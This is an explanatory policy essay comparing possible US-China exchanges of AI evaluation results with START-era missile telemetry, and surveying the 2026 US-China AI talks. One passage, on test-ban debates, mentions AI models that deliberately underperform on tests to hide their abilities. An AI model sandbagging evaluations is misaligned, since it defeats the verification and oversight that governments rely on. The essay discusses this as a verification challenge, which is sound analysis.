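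Developers would have to test models during training as well as before release, because a model could far exceed the threshold before its next test. If a model's score rises by 4 points a month and its developer tests it every six months, the model could cross the threshold just after one test and be 24 points above it by the next. Monthly tests would reduce that gap to 4 points. Daley similarly notes that a chip-monitoring system gives information but no warning if it finds a prohibited training run only after somebody has copied the model.

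A developer whose model had reached 28 percent might also put off the next test. The clause would have to require tests on a fixed schedule so that companies couldn't benefit from delaying them.

The precautions themselves would be harder to agree on. If State A announced that it had moved the weights to a secure data center, State B would want proof. But a visit to the data center, or a detailed description of its defenses, would help State B if it ever wanted to steal the model. START's counting rule didn't require such proof, because each side could apply the new number itself.

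### Warning without a limit

The telemetry exchanged under New START was not used to verify any limit, and states could exchange AI performance data on the same basis. A false record would then make the other state's estimate of capabilities less accurate, but it would not hide a breach. Daley calls an exchange that only provides warning a weaker bargain than a cap on capabilities, but still a useful one, because both sides can continue development with less risk of an expensive surprise.

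He thinks such a bargain is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a lead will last. If a large lead in AI could become permanent, the trailing country might welcome a warning, but the leader would have little reason to give one.

Chan, by contrast, said of the current talks that Trump has more leeway to approve discussions with China because he is confident the United States is ahead. Both views may be right, because the leading state risks very little by talking, while handing over test records could show its rival what to aim for.

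*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former officials' view that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably hope to learn similar things about the United States, and might resent an exchange in which most of the information went to Washington.

The two states would therefore probably disagree about which models to include. If they exchanged records only for models already on sale, China would probably learn more, because the United States can already test many Chinese models itself. The United States might then ask for records of unreleased Chinese models, or of models used by the Chinese military, and China could ask for the American equivalents. Under New START, Russia avoided this problem by choosing which of its test flights to share telemetry from.

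### Evaluations or computing power

Some proposals for AI agreements rely on tests. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the United States and China next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. According to Fujimoto and Benz, Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison called in a 2023 article for mandatory, extensive stress tests of new models and for talks with China. Neither proposal requires a state to give the other its results, but without seeing some of them, a state would struggle to tell whether its rival's developers were doing the tests.

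Daley's plan for declaring large training runs relies on computing power instead. Such runs need so many chips and so much electricity that a monitor might notice one before there is a finished model to test. But a large run may still produce a model that performs worse than expected.

Chip records and test results therefore complement each other, roughly as launcher counts and telemetry did. Baker's suggested rule combines the two by making the decision to stop a training run depend on a hacking test. An agreement could also require developers to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. Chip records would then help show which tests were missing.

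Daley's argument centers on the fact that both methods reveal secrets. He draws on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who hold that arms control is rare because the access a state needs for reassurance can also show it where its rival is vulnerable. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compared missile silos with biotechnology. A silo stays in one place, has one purpose and is visible from above, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may be full of commercial secrets.

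Daley places AI computing somewhere between the two. A large cluster of chips is easy to see, but it might train a commercial product one week and do military work the next. An inspector who checks for a prohibited run could learn how quickly the country can assemble computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

Test results reveal less about a country's factories and more about its models. A supervised rerun can show what a model answers without showing how the company trained it. But a government that wants to keep its hacking ability secret would reveal that ability by sharing a model's hacking score. Daley wants monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else an inspector might learn, which may be impossible for a hacking score.

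Doubts about verification can also come from domestic opponents of an agreement. In Nancy Gallagher's history of the debate over a complete nuclear test ban, which Daley cites, opponents made the most generous assumptions about how well a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, while supporters stressed how difficult this would be. Opponents of an AI agreement could argue similarly about models that deliberately do badly on tests. The problem is real, but a politician who wants no agreement could treat every low score as a possible deception, and repeating the tests would not rule that out.

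Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, compared verification across 31 arms control agreements. They gave each one a score from 0 to 100, based on the number of verification mechanisms, how much access inspectors had, whether inspections were automatic, and three other factors:

| Agreement | Verification score |
|---|---|
| START | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty, on intermediate-range missiles | 53.74 |
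| JCPOA, the 2015 Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 |
| Open Skies, on observation flights | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, with large exceptions such as the Biological Weapons Convention. Wan and colleagues conclude that politics explains the exceptions better than danger does. They argue that the strongest systems came from political symmetry, as when Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand rigorous checks from each other. The Iran deal fits this explanation badly, because its nuclear limits applied only to Iran.

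For AI, they expect reporting requirements and checks triggered by agreed events to be more feasible than deep access to systems and training data. That favors the second and third clauses over the first. But their scores are a poor guide to the value of performance data. The scores for START and New START differ by less than 2 points, although the telemetry exchange shrank from nearly every flight test under START to one a year under New START. The scores measure verification mechanisms, and two agreements with similar mechanisms can reveal very different amounts about what a weapon can do.

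### Whether shared scores would speed up the race

Opponents of an exchange could reasonably say that shared scores would make AI competition worse. A government that learns it is behind may spend more to catch up, and one that learns its lead is small may hurry to keep it.

Supporters of an exchange could reply that states already estimate how well their rivals' models perform and act on those estimates. American and British testers, for example, evaluate Chinese models. A government that is unsure of the gap between its own models and a rival's may prepare for the worst case even without shared data.

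Accurate data doesn't always reassure people. If the Soviet Union had released its throw-weight figures for the SS-25 and SS-13 during the 1980s dispute, the figures would have confirmed American fears.

The reply is strongest for open-weight models, since anyone with enough chips can already measure them. It is weaker for models that companies keep closed and weakest for models they have not released. If a rival learned that an unreleased model can do something no public model can, it would know that the goal is achievable, which may be the most useful thing a competitor can know. But warnings would also be most useful for unreleased models.

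An AI agreement could copy START's rule against publishing the other side's data. That would keep the results out of public rankings and company advertising, but the governments receiving them could still respond by spending more.

### Getting the results from companies

Governments owned the missiles whose data they exchanged, but private companies build and test many of the leading AI models. Fujimoto and Benz cite Kissinger and Allison's concern that companies competing for first place may give too little weight to national interests. AI also changes faster than nuclear weapons did, so a model could be out of date by the time diplomats agreed on how to test it.

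A government that wants to exchange AI results must first get them from the companies that have them. It could require disclosure by law, make it a condition of government contracts, or ask companies to volunteer. A voluntary arrangement would be quicker, but if a company withdrew, its government could not keep its promise to the other state. Daley's proposal assumes national laws that bind laboratories and data center operators.

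Governments have begun to build some of this access. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require developers of general-purpose models to provide documentation, including foreign developers that sell in the EU. If the documentation is not enough, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. These powers could give European officials results from American and Chinese companies, but they don't require the American or Chinese government to exchange anything.

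American arrangements depend more on companies' cooperation. ANI reported that Anthropic committed in September 2026 to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. On September 29, the Associated Press reported that Trump and six American technology companies had signed a White House accord. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

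An auditor inside an American company could make the record of a test more believable by confirming that the test took place as described. But neither the accord nor the pledges give a foreign government the right to see that record. A company might welcome an auditor it helped choose and still strongly oppose sending transcripts to Beijing, where its Chinese competitors might obtain them.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

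The United States and China have not announced any AI arrangement that includes an exchange of test results. On September 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. According to Stanciuc, he told reporters that it was important to move "from opaque to more transparency", but presented the idea as a way to communicate rather than a treaty.

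Later that week, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed on a channel for incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese text has "AI".

Neither passage defines an incident. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI, or a market crash. Two governments could agree to report "incidents" and discover during the first emergency that they meant different things. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar disagreement over the word "impedes" in SALT II.

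The channel is more like the 1988 agreement on missile launch notifications than the telemetry exchange. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher also quoted by The Straits Times, gave the example of AI agents getting into the other country's sensitive infrastructure. A quick message could help explain that nobody had ordered an attack. States might learn something about what the agents could do, but only after the incident.

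In a November 10 speech reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent came closer to the subject of test data, saying he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Because practices are methods, the United States could explain how it tests a model for hacking ability without telling China how any model scored. Under START, the equivalent would have been describing the format of a telemetry tape without handing over the tape. Exchanging methods could still be useful, because two states that tested models in similar ways could more easily interpret each other's results if they ever exchanged them.

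Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, said more generally that Xi told Trump the two countries should keep AI under human control. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

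Test scores would do little to verify that promise. They could show that a system was able to choose targets without a person, but not whether a commander had let it do so.

Trade officials run the US-China AI dialogue. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quoted China's Commerce Ministry as saying that the first session, in September, took place under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, said that the governments had set the next session for November 27 and were preparing it under the same mechanism.

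This gives the dialogue regular meetings and senior attention, but also ties it to a relationship that could worsen over tariffs or rare earths. The current trade truce expires on January 10, 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*. Before then, Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15.
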